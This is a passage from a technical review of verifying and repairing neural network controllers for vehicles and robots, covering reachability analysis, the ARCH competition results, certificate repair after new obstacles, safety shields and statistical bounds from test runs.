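If no box touches the unsafe set, the controller is certified safe from every state in the first box for as many steps as the analysis covered. If a new box also lies entirely inside the previous one, all later boxes will stay inside it too, and the certificate has no time limit.

The example of the car driving at a wall shows how much error the enlargement in part 3 can add. The car starts 10 to 50 metres away and follows the rule u = (x − 1)/2, now updated every 0.1 seconds, so its starting speed is between 4.5 and 24.5 metres per second. After one step, the car is at least 9.55 metres from the wall. A simple analysis gives a minimum of only 7.55 metres, because it combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, even though a car at 10 metres drives at 4.5 metres per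 second. The error grows with every step. After four steps, the computed box extends to 0.31 metres from the wall, well inside the unsafe set, while any real car is still more than 8 metres away.

This controller never enters the unsafe set, so the alarm is false. Because an analysis can fail even when a controller is safe, proving that a controller is dangerous requires finding an actual run that enters the unsafe set.

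Two common methods reduce the error. The first is to split the starting box. With pieces 1 metre long, the false alarm comes after 3 seconds instead of 0.4. The second is to keep track of how the speed depends on the distance. The next distance is then exactly 0.95x + 0.05, and the false alarm disappears. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used program that combines the two methods. The program bounds a network's output with linear functions of the input, splits any box for which the bounds are inconclusive, and can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

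Linear bounds on a neural network are always somewhat loose. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) explains that exact analysis is possible in principle but often takes too much computation, so researchers use verifiers that are sound but incomplete. Such a verifier never certifies an unsafe controller, but it may fail to certify a safe one.

### The ARCH competition

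Every year, the developers of several verification tools run them on the same set of tasks in a friendly competition at the ARCH workshop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition for neural network controllers, in which four tools took part. Five took part in the 2025 edition, which *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes. Both editions had the same 12 tasks, which include cruise control, balancing pendulums, flying a quadrotor, avoiding another aircraft and docking a spacecraft. Each task has one or more trained controllers, a box of possible starting states, a requirement and a time limit.

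The table shows some of the 2026 results. A dash means that the report lists no result.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified, 3 s | verified, 3 s | verified, 0.1 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 58 min | – | unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | verified, 67 s | – | verified, 14 min |
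| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | falsified | falsified | – | falsified |
| Navigation, ordinary training | verified, 7 min | verified, 2 min | – | not verified |
| Navigation, training on sets of states | verified, 2 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 33 s | verified, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |

The two double pendulum controllers have different requirements, so the table doesn't show that the "less robust" one is safer.

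CORA could not verify the double pendulum controller, and JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor controller or the navigation controller with ordinary training, although two other tools verified each of these for the full starting box. The failures were caused by the tools' approximations rather than the controllers. Training also affects how hard a controller is to verify. On the navigation task, CORA needed 7 minutes for the controller trained on individual states and 2 seconds for the one trained on sets of states.

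When a tool can't verify the full starting box, its developers sometimes report a result for a smaller one, so a "verified" result may not cover the full box. JuliaReach verified the quadrotor from a box 100 times narrower in each of six variables, which has a trillionth of the original volume. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, CORA verified a box 40% as wide as the original in each of four variables, which has under 3% of the volume.

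The verdicts have hardly changed since 2025, and the main progress has been in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The tasks are also small. Their controllers have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, whereas the delivery drone's controller has 72 inputs, including those for its eight neighbours.

The docking task remains unsolved. A spacecraft approaching another must stay under a speed limit of 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for every metre between them. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this limit, which is the only nonlinear requirement in the competition. The box of starting states probably makes it worse. At its nearest corner, 99 metres from the target, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the box includes speeds of up to 0.396, so an approximation error of 8 millimetres per second is enough to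 cause a false alarm.

### Searching backwards for a repair

ReachECO, the repair method of Kresse and colleagues, works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and choose one fixed action in each. They use differentiable weightless controllers, networks that have this property and run as circuits of small lookup tables. If a box of states lies inside one cell, the action is known exactly, so the only errors in the analysis come from the dynamics and from using boxes to represent sets of states.

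The action that needs changing may come many steps before the crash. In the cruise control task, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Every 0.1 seconds the controller sets the relative acceleration, which can be up to 100 metres per second squared in either direction, about ten times what a normal car can manage. At a closing speed of 40 metres per second, the car needs 8 metres to stop closing in, so the controller has to brake while the gap is still more than 8 metres. If the gap is 7 metres, even full braking ends in a collision about a quarter of a second later, and changing the last action before the collision would not prevent it. At a closing speed of 140 metres per second, the car would need 14 steps of full braking to stop closing in.

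States from which a failure is unavoidable form what the paper calls the losing set. ReachECO usually doesn't know this set in advance and discovers parts of it during the repair:

1. The forward analysis runs until it finds a box from which the controller's action could lead into the unsafe set or a known part of the losing set.
2. A search tries other actions from that box. One action can lead to several new boxes, and each of those needs a safe action too.
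3. If no action works, the search goes back to the preceding box and looks for a sequence that is safe for one step longer. It adds any box from which every action fails to the losing set.
4. A constraint solver combines the repairs. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so the solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies them all, preferably close to the original. If there is none, the search goes back further.
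5. The forward analysis resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The result is either a certificate or "unknown". Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that its certificates are valid. They also prove that it finds a repair whenever one exists among the actions it tries, provided the approximation is tight enough to confirm it and the solver doesn't run out of time. The repair is a small extra circuit that corrects the controller's output in the changed cells and leaves it identical, bit for bit, everywhere else. Further training doesn't guarantee this, because it changes weights that affect the network's behaviour everywhere.

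### Results for cruise control and docking

Before repair, each of the five cruise control networks collided in 12% to 33% of its 1,000 simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and certified them safe for unlimited time. This took 19 seconds on average when ReachECO was given only the unsafe set and full braking was the only alternative action it tried. The repaired controllers chose a different action from the originals in about 13% of states. When the losing set was also supplied in advance, the repair took 2 seconds and changed the action in about 8% of states.

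For comparison, Kresse and colleagues tested STLGym, a method that trains a controller further with a reward for satisfying a formal safety rule. Here that reward was proportional to the smallest gap so far in the run. They did five training runs and saved ten versions of the controller from each. All 50 versions collided in some runs that started close to the losing set, so none reached 100% empirical safety. The ordinary reward also fell sharply in some of the training runs.

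The comparison is a little unfair to STLGym, because ReachECO was given the hint to try full braking and STLGym started from a different type of network. The results also don't rule out retraining as a way to produce a safe controller. Kresse and colleagues built two other methods in which a verifier found the failing regions and ordinary supervised training corrected them. Both produced certified controllers, but they needed the losing set in advance. One took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97% of states, and the other took 29 minutes and changed it in 48%. With the same information, ReachECO took 2 seconds.

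The docking task was much larger. Its analysis ran for more than 850 steps, until every box had reached the target. Kresse and colleagues trained three controllers and tested each in 1,000 runs that started on a circle 130 metres from the target, and in further runs from the starting box.

| Controller | Safe runs from the circle | Safe runs from the starting box | Cells changed | Time to repair and certify |
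|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 5 | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 95.6% | 100% | 0 | 23 minutes |
| 3 | 96.0% | 75.9% | 3,309 | 65 minutes |

ReachECO certified all three from a larger starting box than the competition's, and until docking rather than for the competition's 40 seconds. This doesn't solve the competition's task, because the controllers are different. Kresse and colleagues list the competition's own controller as not verified.

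The repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the roughly 690 million created by dividing each of four variables into 162 intervals. That percentage understates the size of the repair because the spacecraft never enters most cells, and the changed ones lie mainly around the docking point, where every successful run has to go. About 24% of the runs from the starting box were unsafe before the repair, and each of those must have passed through at least one changed cell. The extra circuit needed about 6,400 lookup tables, nearly as many as the controller's 6,900. A simpler repair that ignored which cells the spacecraft could reach would have needed at least 120,000.

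### A thousand clean runs and no certificate

In the third task, Car2D, a car has to drive around two rectangular obstacles. Its state is its two coordinates, heading and speed, and the controller updates once a second. The original controller had no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 runs from random states in the starting box, but reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps and could not certify it. ReachECO repaired and certified the controller in 42 seconds by changing the steering in 39 of 40,000 cells, some of which the sampled runs hardly ever passed through.

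Kresse and colleagues give two possible explanations but do not determine which is correct. The original controller may have had a rare failure that the sampled runs missed. If the car crashed only from 1/5,000 of the starting box, a set of 1,000 random runs would miss the failure 82% of the time.

Alternatively, the controller may have been safe and the approximation too cautious. A one-second step leaves plenty of room for error. A car with an uncertain heading and speed ends up somewhere in a curved patch, and the smallest box around that patch includes corners the car can't reach. The next step starts from those corners as well. The analysis also accounts for the car's movement between updates by enlarging the box equally in all directions, even though a car can't move sideways.

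ReachECO removes some false alarms by rechecking possible failures. It normally merges boxes that lie in the same cell to save time. When it finds a possible failure, it repeats the relevant steps without merging, and it divides the second between updates into 100 slices instead of 10. The Car2D alarm survived both checks, which makes a real failure somewhat more likely. But in the three competition cases where one tool failed and others succeeded, the controller was safe, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the Car2D alarm is real.

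Two further tests, neither of which Kresse and colleagues report, could settle it. ReachECO can trace a failing box back step by step, so it could identify the part of the starting box that led to the alarm. A researcher could then run the original controller a million times from that part alone, or use an optimiser to look for the start that brings the car closest to an obstacle. A single collision would prove that the failure was real. A researcher could also split that part into much smaller boxes and repeat the analysis. If none of them touches an obstacle, the original controller was safe. If both tests are inconclusive, the size of the boxes that remain unresolved at least limits how common a failure could be.

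Whether the failure was real matters little to someone who just wants a safe car, because the repaired controller is certified either way and the changes are small. It matters more for judging simulated tests. If the failure was real, the tests missed a crash that could happen within seconds of the start, despite a 100% safety rate over 1,000 runs; otherwise, the test result was correct and the repair was unnecessary. The same question applies to the first docking controller, which was safe in every sampled run but needed changes in five cells.

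### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to a particular starting box. ReachECO certified the second docking controller without changes, yet the controller broke the speed limit in 4.4% of runs from the 130-metre circle, most of which lies outside the certified box. For cruise control, the certified region covers about 96% of the states within 100 metres of the car in front from which the car can still avoid a collision. The remaining 4% includes the states closest to the losing set.

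Certificates also differ in the length of time they cover. In the competition's cruise control task, "verified" means safe for five seconds. The certificates from Kresse and colleagues have no time limit, but in their model the car in front never changes speed. In the competition's version that car brakes suddenly, so neither certificate is simply stronger than the other.

Small differences in the model can reverse the verification result. Three of the competition's tools verified a controller that balances a single pendulum and updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse controllers that update continuously, and under that assumption the same controller failed. In the aircraft task, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can choose among several accelerations. From one of the starting descent rates, the aircraft keep a safe distance if the pilot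 always chooses the middle acceleration, but not if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

None of these certificates covers sensor errors, delays, faulty motors or anything else the model leaves out. In Kresse and colleagues' tasks, the controller always receives the exact state. An obstacle that appears after certification isn't covered either.

### Laser scans and camera images

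Most real machines have to work out their state from sensors, which makes verification much harder. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to verify such a machine, a one-tenth-scale racing car that steered through a corridor with right-angled turns using only a laser scanner. A full scan has 1,081 rays, each measuring the distance to the nearest wall. To count as safe, the car had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds.

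The verification tool Verisig could handle about 40 of the 1,081 rays from the car's scanner. When the car's position is uncertain, a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls. The analysis has to follow both possibilities, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rays. Analyzing the neural network took about 10% of the computing time, and analyzing the car and its scanner took the rest.

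Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car with twelve controllers that used 21 rays each. Verisig had verified ten of these controllers. Each controller made ten runs in a corridor with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten more with the surfaces uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is an easier standard than the one used in verification.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
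|---|---|---|
| Ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Reflections were the main cause of the crashes. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the scanner reports open space where there is a wall. The model didn't include such errors, so the certificate was correct for the model but didn't apply to the uncovered corridor, where one verified controller crashed in all ten runs.

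The two unverified controllers drove just as safely as the verified ones when the surfaces were covered, so the results don't really support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlated strongly with safe driving there. How easily a controller could be verified may be more informative. Seven controllers passed when Verisig split the starting range into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, and they were safe in 74% of the uncovered runs. The three that needed pieces of 0.2 centimetres were safe in 40% of theirs. But six of the seven were trained with a different algorithm from the other three, which could also explain the gap.

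Since then, researchers have moved on to controllers that read camera images. No equation gives the image a camera will record in a given state, so they train a second network to generate images from the state and extra inputs that represent conditions such as lighting. The verifier analyses this network, the controller and the dynamics together.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied this to emergency braking. Their procedure first simulates many runs to look for failures, then applies several kinds of forward and backward reachability analysis to the rest. It counts a region as resolved if it either verifies the region or finds a failure in it, so the percentages resolved are not safety rates. With an existing greyscale image generator, it resolved the whole state space, 38% of which an earlier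 verifier had left undecided. With their own colour image generator, it resolved more than 80%. Combining simulation with finer analysis is also close to what is needed to answer the Car2D question.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, verify individual starting states instead of a whole box. They draw 2,000 at random and check each one against every image that the generator could produce. They then subtract three percentage points from the share that pass to get a lower bound on the probability of safety, with 95% confidence, so the bound is only 97% even if every state passes. Their tests included a real one-tenth-scale car, but the generated images for the driving tasks were greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels.

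Both methods depend on how well the generator matches the camera. The guarantee from Ma and colleagues holds only if every real image is close to one the generator can produce. They tested this by measuring the average error on a set of test images, which is little evidence about the worst case. Akinwande and colleagues give each of their generator's extra inputs a physical meaning and a range, so it is clear which conditions a certificate covers. However, they trained the generator on simulated camera images, so a certificate would cover a reflection like the ones in the 2020 corridor only if someone had thought to include it.

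## Repair when new obstacles appear after deployment

A certificate rules out only the unsafe states that someone listed when making it. For example, the car that starts 10 to 50 metres from a wall has the barrier function B(x) = x − 1, and its safety proof is correct but covers only the wall. If someone leaves a crate between 6 and 7 metres from the wall, B is between 5 and 6 there, which still counts as safe, and the car drives into the crate.

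Lv and colleagues repair such certificates for machines that do repetitive work in places that seldom change, as in mining and inspection. Their method starts from a valid certificate, unlike the monitor-based repair used for the drone.

### A second certificate inside a box

The method draws a box around the new obstacle and leaves the controller and certificate unchanged outside it. By default, the box extends beyond the obstacle by twice the obstacle's width on each side, so the crate's box runs from 4 to 9 metres. Inside the box, the method looks for a local certificate, B_new. With the signs used so far (the paper reverses them), B_new must be zero or more wherever a run can enter the box, must be negative in the obstacle, and must not fall too fast. Time moves in steps here, so the last condition means that the next value of B_new must be at least λ times the current one, for a constant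 λ between 0 and 1.

The old controller drives the car into the crate, so the repair needs a new control rule as well as a new certificate. Inside the box, the rule u = (x − 7.5)/2 works with the certificate B_new(x) = x − 7.5. If the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, B_new is above 1 wherever the car enters and shrinks by 5% per step. It therefore stays positive, and the car never comes closer to the wall than 7.5 metres.

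For neural networks, the search has up to three stages:

1. Refit the last layer of an existing certificate. The earlier layers turn a state into a list of features, and the last layer adds these up with a weight for each. The method stretches and shifts the new box to match the region of the old certificate, keeps the features and recalculates only the weights.
2. If no weights work, adjust the controller as well. The program changes the controller in the direction that reduces the remaining violations, then recalculates the weights, and repeats.
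3. If that takes too long, train a new controller and certificate from scratch, but only inside the box.

The first stage is fast because, with the features and controller fixed, each condition is a linear inequality in the weights, so linear programming can find the weights that violate the inequalities least. The program checks the conditions on a grid and requires each to hold with a margin that depends on the grid spacing and on how fast the functions can change between grid points. If no violation remains, the conditions hold at every state in the box, not only at the grid points.

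### Joining the two certificates

A detour around the obstacle could bring the machine out of the box in a state that the old controller can't handle. Lv and colleagues therefore use reachability analysis to find the states just before and just after each possible border crossing, and compare the two certificates there. They may multiply B_new by any positive constant α to make the values fit:

- On the way in, α times the lowest B_new after the crossing must be at least λ times the highest B before it.
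- On the way out, the lowest B after the crossing must be at least αλ times the highest B_new before it.

Suppose λ is 0.5. If B is at most 4 before entry and B_new is at least 1 after it, α must be at least 2. If B_new is at most 2 before exit and B is at least 3 after it, α can be at most 3. Any α from 2 to 3 therefore joins the two certificates. The check is stricter than safety requires, because a value of zero or more after every crossing would be enough.

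Each later obstacle gets its own box, and the method assumes that no single step leads from one box into another. The proof for later obstacles also assumes that the earlier border checks still hold, which seems to be a gap. A detour around the second obstacle might bring the machine into the first box at a state that was unreachable before, and the first check would not have covered that state. Repeating the earlier checks after every repair would close the gap. Each check took between 41 and 72 seconds on the pendulum task below.

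### Twenty added obstacles

Lv and colleagues tested the method on four small tasks, adding five randomly placed obstacles to each, one after another. Two of the tasks, B1 and B2, are standard nonlinear control problems. The third is mountain car, in which a car has to get up a hill. *Verisig* (2018) also uses it as a test case. In the fourth, a pendulum has to swing up and stay upright. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists two state variables for B1 and three for the pendulum.

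Local repair succeeded in all 20 cases. Full retraining, which covers the whole state space, exceeded its 7,200-second limit in 17 of those cases. The table gives times in seconds.

| Task | Full retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, later obstacles | Stage 3 alone, all obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14–15 | 195–271 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 11–54 | 197–249 |
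| Mountain car | 1,114 | 322 | 28–29 | 173–239 |
| Pendulum | over 7,200 | 932 | 83–86 | 635–715 |

The paper's headline figure is that local repair is 17.3 times faster than full retraining on average. This average covers only the three cases in which full retraining finished, where local repair was 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster. The 17 cases in which full retraining timed out are stronger evidence for local repair than this average.

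The last column suggests that much of the benefit comes from limiting training to the box. Training from scratch inside the box took less than 12 minutes in every case, while training from scratch on the whole state space usually did not succeed within two hours. Reusing an old certificate then cut most repairs to seconds. Lv and colleagues also tried full retraining at two higher learning rates, and every run timed out. They did not try full retraining from the existing networks, which would have been a fairer test of whether the box is necessary.

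Refitting the last layer was enough for 15 of the 20 obstacles, but never for the first one. On mountain car and the pendulum, the first obstacle needed all three stages. For later obstacles, the method could start from a local certificate instead of the original one, and the first stage always succeeded. This is probably because the default box places every obstacle in the same relative position, so stretching one box onto another also lines up the obstacles. An operator might save time by repairing for a made-up obstacle before deployment, though the paper doesn't test this.

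Some of the obstacles may also have been easy. On each of B1 and B2, the first stage could handle the last three obstacles even when it started from the original certificate. If it also kept the original controller, as the method's description implies, that controller already avoided all six obstacles and lacked only a proof that it did.

Repair also depends on the size of the box. When Lv and colleagues reduced the margin around the third obstacle to 60% of the default, repair failed on all four tasks, presumably because too little room remained for a detour. When they increased the margin to 140%, the first stage was no longer enough on any of the tasks.

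After five obstacles, the average reward over 1,000 runs was 16.2% below that of the original controller. This percentage is only a rough measure of lost performance because it depends on where each task's reward scale has its zero, and the pendulum's average rewards are negative.

These obstacles also differ from physical ones in that each is a box of states, which in mountain car means a range of positions combined with a range of speeds. A boulder on the track would block its position at every speed, so no controller could get past one between the car and the summit. Yet the repaired controller's average reward was still above 93 after three obstacles had appeared, on a task that gives 100 for reaching the top and subtracts a penalty for effort. The obstacles must have covered only some speeds, or positions the car did not need.

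### From the test to a machine in service

Lv and colleagues measure repair time from when the obstacle's position is already known. They leave out detection because a shield would need it too. That is fair for comparing the two methods, but a real machine would take longer to respond than the times in the table. The first repair on the pendulum took over 15 minutes even without detection, and the machine would have to stop or use some other protection in the meantime.

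The proof covers runs that begin in the original starting set, which must lie outside the box. If a crate falls just in front of a moving car, the car may already be inside the box, in a state from which no controller can avoid a crash. The repaired certificate therefore covers later runs, but not necessarily the one in progress.

The method also depends on an accurate model of the dynamics and on perception that locates the whole obstacle. If a sensor places the crate half a metre too far away, the repair can produce a valid proof about the wrong unsafe set. Lv and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacle or the safety margins when the size of such errors is known, but they don't test this. The obstacle must also stay still, because the unsafe set can't change while the machine uses the new certificate.

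### Repair or a shield

The shield in the comparison comes from *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024). Like PS2-RL in the quadrotor loop test, the shield allows an action only if a backup controller could still bring the machine to safety afterwards. Otherwise, a planner searches a few steps ahead for actions that keep recovery possible and make progress on the task. The backup controller takes over only if the planner finds no such actions.

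Lv and colleagues ran repair and the shield 200 times each in 12 settings: four tasks (mountain car, the pendulum, B1 and B2) with one, two or three new obstacles. Repair had a 100% success rate in all 12. The shield had 100% in ten, but with three obstacles it had 97% on B1 and 99% on B2. Repair also took less time in total and earned slightly more reward in every setting.

| Task, one new obstacle | Repair, total time | Shield, total time over 200 runs | Runs before repair takes less time |
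|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 270 s | about 50 |
| B2 | 50 s | 102 s | about 98 |
| Mountain car | 322 s | 588 s | about 109 |
| Pendulum | 932 s | 1,403 s | about 133 |

The last column assumes that the shield takes equally long in every run. The shield's total time works out at 0.3 to 0.6 seconds per intervention, close to the 0.4 seconds that Banerjee and colleagues report for one planning step in unoptimised Python code. If planning takes most of that time, repair would need about 500 to 1,330 runs to catch up with a shield ten times faster.

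The success rates are harder to interpret, because the paper defines them only as the percentage of successful runs. If success means only avoiding collisions, the shield's failures are surprising, since it guarantees safety when its model is exact and the machine starts in a state from which the backup controller can recover. Either the test didn't meet one of those conditions or success also requires reaching the goal, so the 97% success rate doesn't necessarily mean a 3% collision rate.

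A shield is better than repair for obstacles that come and go. If a vehicle blocked a mine tunnel for ten minutes, it would be gone before a repair as slow as the pendulum's first one finished, whereas a shield can respond as soon as it has the vehicle's position. Lv and colleagues agree that shielding suits short-lived changes. Banerjee and colleagues tested their shield on eight tasks with moving obstacles, such as a rotating wall with a small gap around the goal. It intervened 24.7 times per run on average, compared with 124.1 for an older shield that always handed control to the backup controller.

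However, this shield needs an exact model of how the obstacles will move, and a planning time of 0.4 seconds is too long for a machine that has to act every 0.1 seconds. If an obstacle stays, a shield could protect the machine until the repair is ready, but neither paper tests this combination.

### What the drone and ship would need

The same test on the delivery drone would first require a valid certificate, which neither Qin and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues could guarantee. The researchers would also have to give the repair program the equations of motion, which are hidden in the original task.

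The number of state variables is a further difficulty. With ten values per variable, the grid has a million points for the ship and 100 million for the drone, before counting data about neighbours. The ship is therefore the more realistic candidate, although ten values per variable may be too few for useful margins.

Moving traffic is harder still, because the unsafe set changes at every step. The fastest repair in the 20 cases took 10.9 seconds, by which time another drone could have flown past. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, describe two ways to include the motion in the certificate from the start. Both need a model of how the obstacles move:

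- Add each obstacle's position to the state, which makes the unsafe set fixed again. For 1,024 drones this adds 3,072 coordinates.
- Keep the state small and use a separate certificate for each time step. A two-minute drone run with a reading every 0.1 seconds would need about 1,200 of them.

Mazouz and colleagues tested both approaches on a simplified quadrotor with four state variables, one moving obstacle and no learned controller. With separate certificates, they proved a 92% to 95% chance of staying safe over ten time steps, after 743 to 903 seconds of computing. When they added the obstacle to the state instead, computing took about as long, and the highest chance they proved was 21%. In the drone and ship tasks, the simulator could supply the other vehicles' future positions, but a real drone or ship would have to predict them.

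A more practical first test would use the static mode of the ship task. The researchers would certify a controller for a fixed set of anchored ships, then anchor one more on the controlled ship's route. The new unsafe set would have to include every heading and speed at that position, because any collision counts as unsafe. They would measure how long the repair takes, how many runs avoid collisions and how many still reach the goal.

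## A landing controller and the number of runs needed

The ship test proposed above would produce a count, such as no collisions in 200 runs. A controller with a perfect record could still have some probability of failure, and the number of runs determines how high that probability could plausibly be. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) presents a procedure for deciding from such counts whether a controller is ready for use, and tests it on a simulated landing craft.

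### What counts as a safe landing

The craft moves in a vertical plane. Its state consists of its horizontal position, altitude, two velocities, pitch angle and pitch rate. The controller sets the thrust and a second input that tilts the craft. Each run starts at a random altitude, speed and pitch, and the simulator adds sensor noise, outside disturbances and variation in how the craft responds to commands.

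A landing is safe only if six conditions all hold at touchdown (the paper gives the limits without units):

- The craft is within 0.20 of the target position.
- Its vertical speed is at most 0.15.
- Its horizontal speed is within 0.15 of the desired value.
- Its pitch angle is at most 0.10.
- The contact reading for the left leg is at least 0.5.
- The contact reading for the right leg is at least 0.5.

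Each run then counts as 1 if the landing was safe and 0 if it wasn't, so the share of safe landings is a run-based safety rate. A gentle landing slightly off target counts the same as a crash, so the failure rate includes more than crashes. The six conditions' separate rates aren't enough to calculate the safety rate. If each condition holds in 99% of runs, all six hold together in 94% to 99% of runs, depending on how often the conditions fail in the same run.

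### From landings to a decision

Let p be the unknown probability that a controller lands safely. Jiang and Yang require p to be at least 0.95. Before any test they treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and they update this with Bayes' rule after each run. After s safe landings and f failures, the probability density of p is proportional to

pˢ (1 − p)ᶠ

This is a beta distribution. The share of it above 0.95 is q, the probability that the controller meets the requirement given the runs so far. Ten safe landings out of ten give a q of only 43%, while 200 out of 200 give 99.997%, although the observed success rate is 100% in both cases.

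The test approves the controller if q reaches 95%, rejects it if q falls to 5%, and otherwise continues with another run. It makes no decision before run 30 and stops at run 100. The 30-run minimum is needed because q starts at 5%, the rejection threshold, so without it the test would reject any controller that failed its first landing.

Under these settings, a controller needs 58 landings without a failure, or 92 with one failure, to be approved. A controller with two failures cannot be approved within 100 runs, and one with four failures in the first 30 runs is rejected.

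### Where reward and observed success misled

Jiang and Yang trained one controller with PPO and saved a copy after every million training steps, up to ten million. They also tested two copies trained with SAC, the algorithm used in the quadrotor tests. The table shows eight of the twelve copies.

| Algorithm and training steps | Observed success | q | Decision | Run at which the test stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
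| PPO, 1 million | 41.3% | 0.0% | reject | 30 |
| PPO, 2 million | 89.8% | 1.2% | reject | 32 |
| PPO, 4 million | 78.9% | 0.0% | reject | 30 |
| PPO, 7 million | 94.1% | 24% | continue | 100 |
| PPO, 8 million | 87.2% | 0.1% | reject | 30 |
| PPO, 10 million | 95.7% | 57% | continue | 100 |
| SAC, 1 million | 88.0% | 0.2% | reject | 30 |
| SAC, 2 million | 99.0% | 96% | approve | 74 |

The last PPO copy is the clearest case of a misleading success rate. Its 95.7% would pass a simple comparison with the requirement, but the chance that its true rate is above 95% is little better than even. Reward was also misleading, since it generally rose during training while the success rate fell from 90% at two million steps to 79% at four million. Some runs with a high reward ended in unsafe landings. Reward adds up over the whole flight, whereas the six conditions apply only at touchdown.

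Two details of the results don't fit the stated procedure. A success rate of 95.7% can't come from exactly 100 runs, although the q values match the nearest whole counts out of 100. Under the rule, the SAC controller also could not have been approved at run 74. It would have been approved at run 58 with no failures, and no earlier than run 92 with one.

Jiang and Yang leave measuring the procedure's error rate to later work, but it can be calculated directly from the simple approval rule. A controller whose true success rate is just below 95% would be approved about 8% of the time. One at 98% would be approved 49% of the time, and one at 99% about 79%. The test is therefore more likely to fail to approve a good controller than to approve a poor one, and most of the good controllers it doesn't approve would reach run 100 without a decision. However, the requirement is modest, since a craft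 that fails one landing in 20 meets it.

### The bound for a clean record

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer without assuming anything about p beforehand. Suppose a controller fails each run with probability r, independently of the other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is so high that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so the test rules that value out. The largest value that remains is where (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

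r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper limit on the failure probability with 95% confidence. It is very close to 3/n when the number of runs, n, is more than about 30. The table applies it to two-minute runs like the delivery drone's.

| Runs without a failure | Failure probability per run is below | Total time in two-minute runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 20 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.7 hours |
| 200 | 1.5% | 6.7 hours |
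| 1,000 | 0.3% | 33 hours |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 100,000 hours |

Ten times as many clean runs lower the limit by a factor of about ten. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes fairly little simulated flight, but showing that it is below one in a million takes more than 11 years of it. A single failure in 50 runs raises the limit from 5.8% to 9.1%.

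The 200-run row applies to Lv and colleagues' comparison of repair with a shield, in which repair had no failures. Based on the runs alone, repair's failure probability in any one setting could still be as high as 1.5%, so their proof matters more than the score. The shield failed six times on one task, which is some evidence that repair is more reliable there, because two equally reliable methods would split six failures that unevenly only about 3% of the time. The shield's two failures on another task are no evidence of a difference, since both would fall on the same method about half the time even if the methods were equally reliable.

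The 1,000 clean runs of the Car2D controller fit the same pattern, since they allow a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

### Hours of exposure in the drone test

Yu and colleagues tested their repaired drone controller in 50 runs of 120 seconds each, or about 1.7 hours of flight. If collisions happen at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3, which for T = 1.67 hours means λ is about 1.8. So even if none of the runs had contained a collision, the test could not have ruled out, at 95% confidence, rates below about 1.8 collisions per hour.

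Assuming a constant rate is a simplification. The quadrotor tests by Wu and colleagues showed that the risk can fall or rise during a run, so the rate over a long flight could be lower or higher than in a two-minute test.

In the actual test, at least one of the 50 runs had a collision, and the published average is consistent with any number from one to all 50. If only one run had a collision, the upper limit on the share of runs with a collision would be 9.1%, and if all 50 did, the lower limit would be 94%.

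### Why 60,000 observations are not 60,000 tests

The 50 drone runs produced 60,000 recorded states. If these were independent and all safe, the formula would imply that the drone is unsafe less than 0.005% of the time, which sounds far better than a 5.8% chance of failure per run.

Readings from the same run aren't independent. A tenth of a second after a safe reading, the drone and its neighbours have hardly moved, so the next reading is very likely to be safe too. The simulator draws the starting positions and routes only once per run, and if those routes never bring another drone close, all 1,200 readings in that run show the same easy situation. Recording the state every hundredth of a second would produce 600,000 readings from the same 50 situations but add almost no new information. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a review of 113 methods for controlling robot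 hands, counts runs instead of frames for the same reason.

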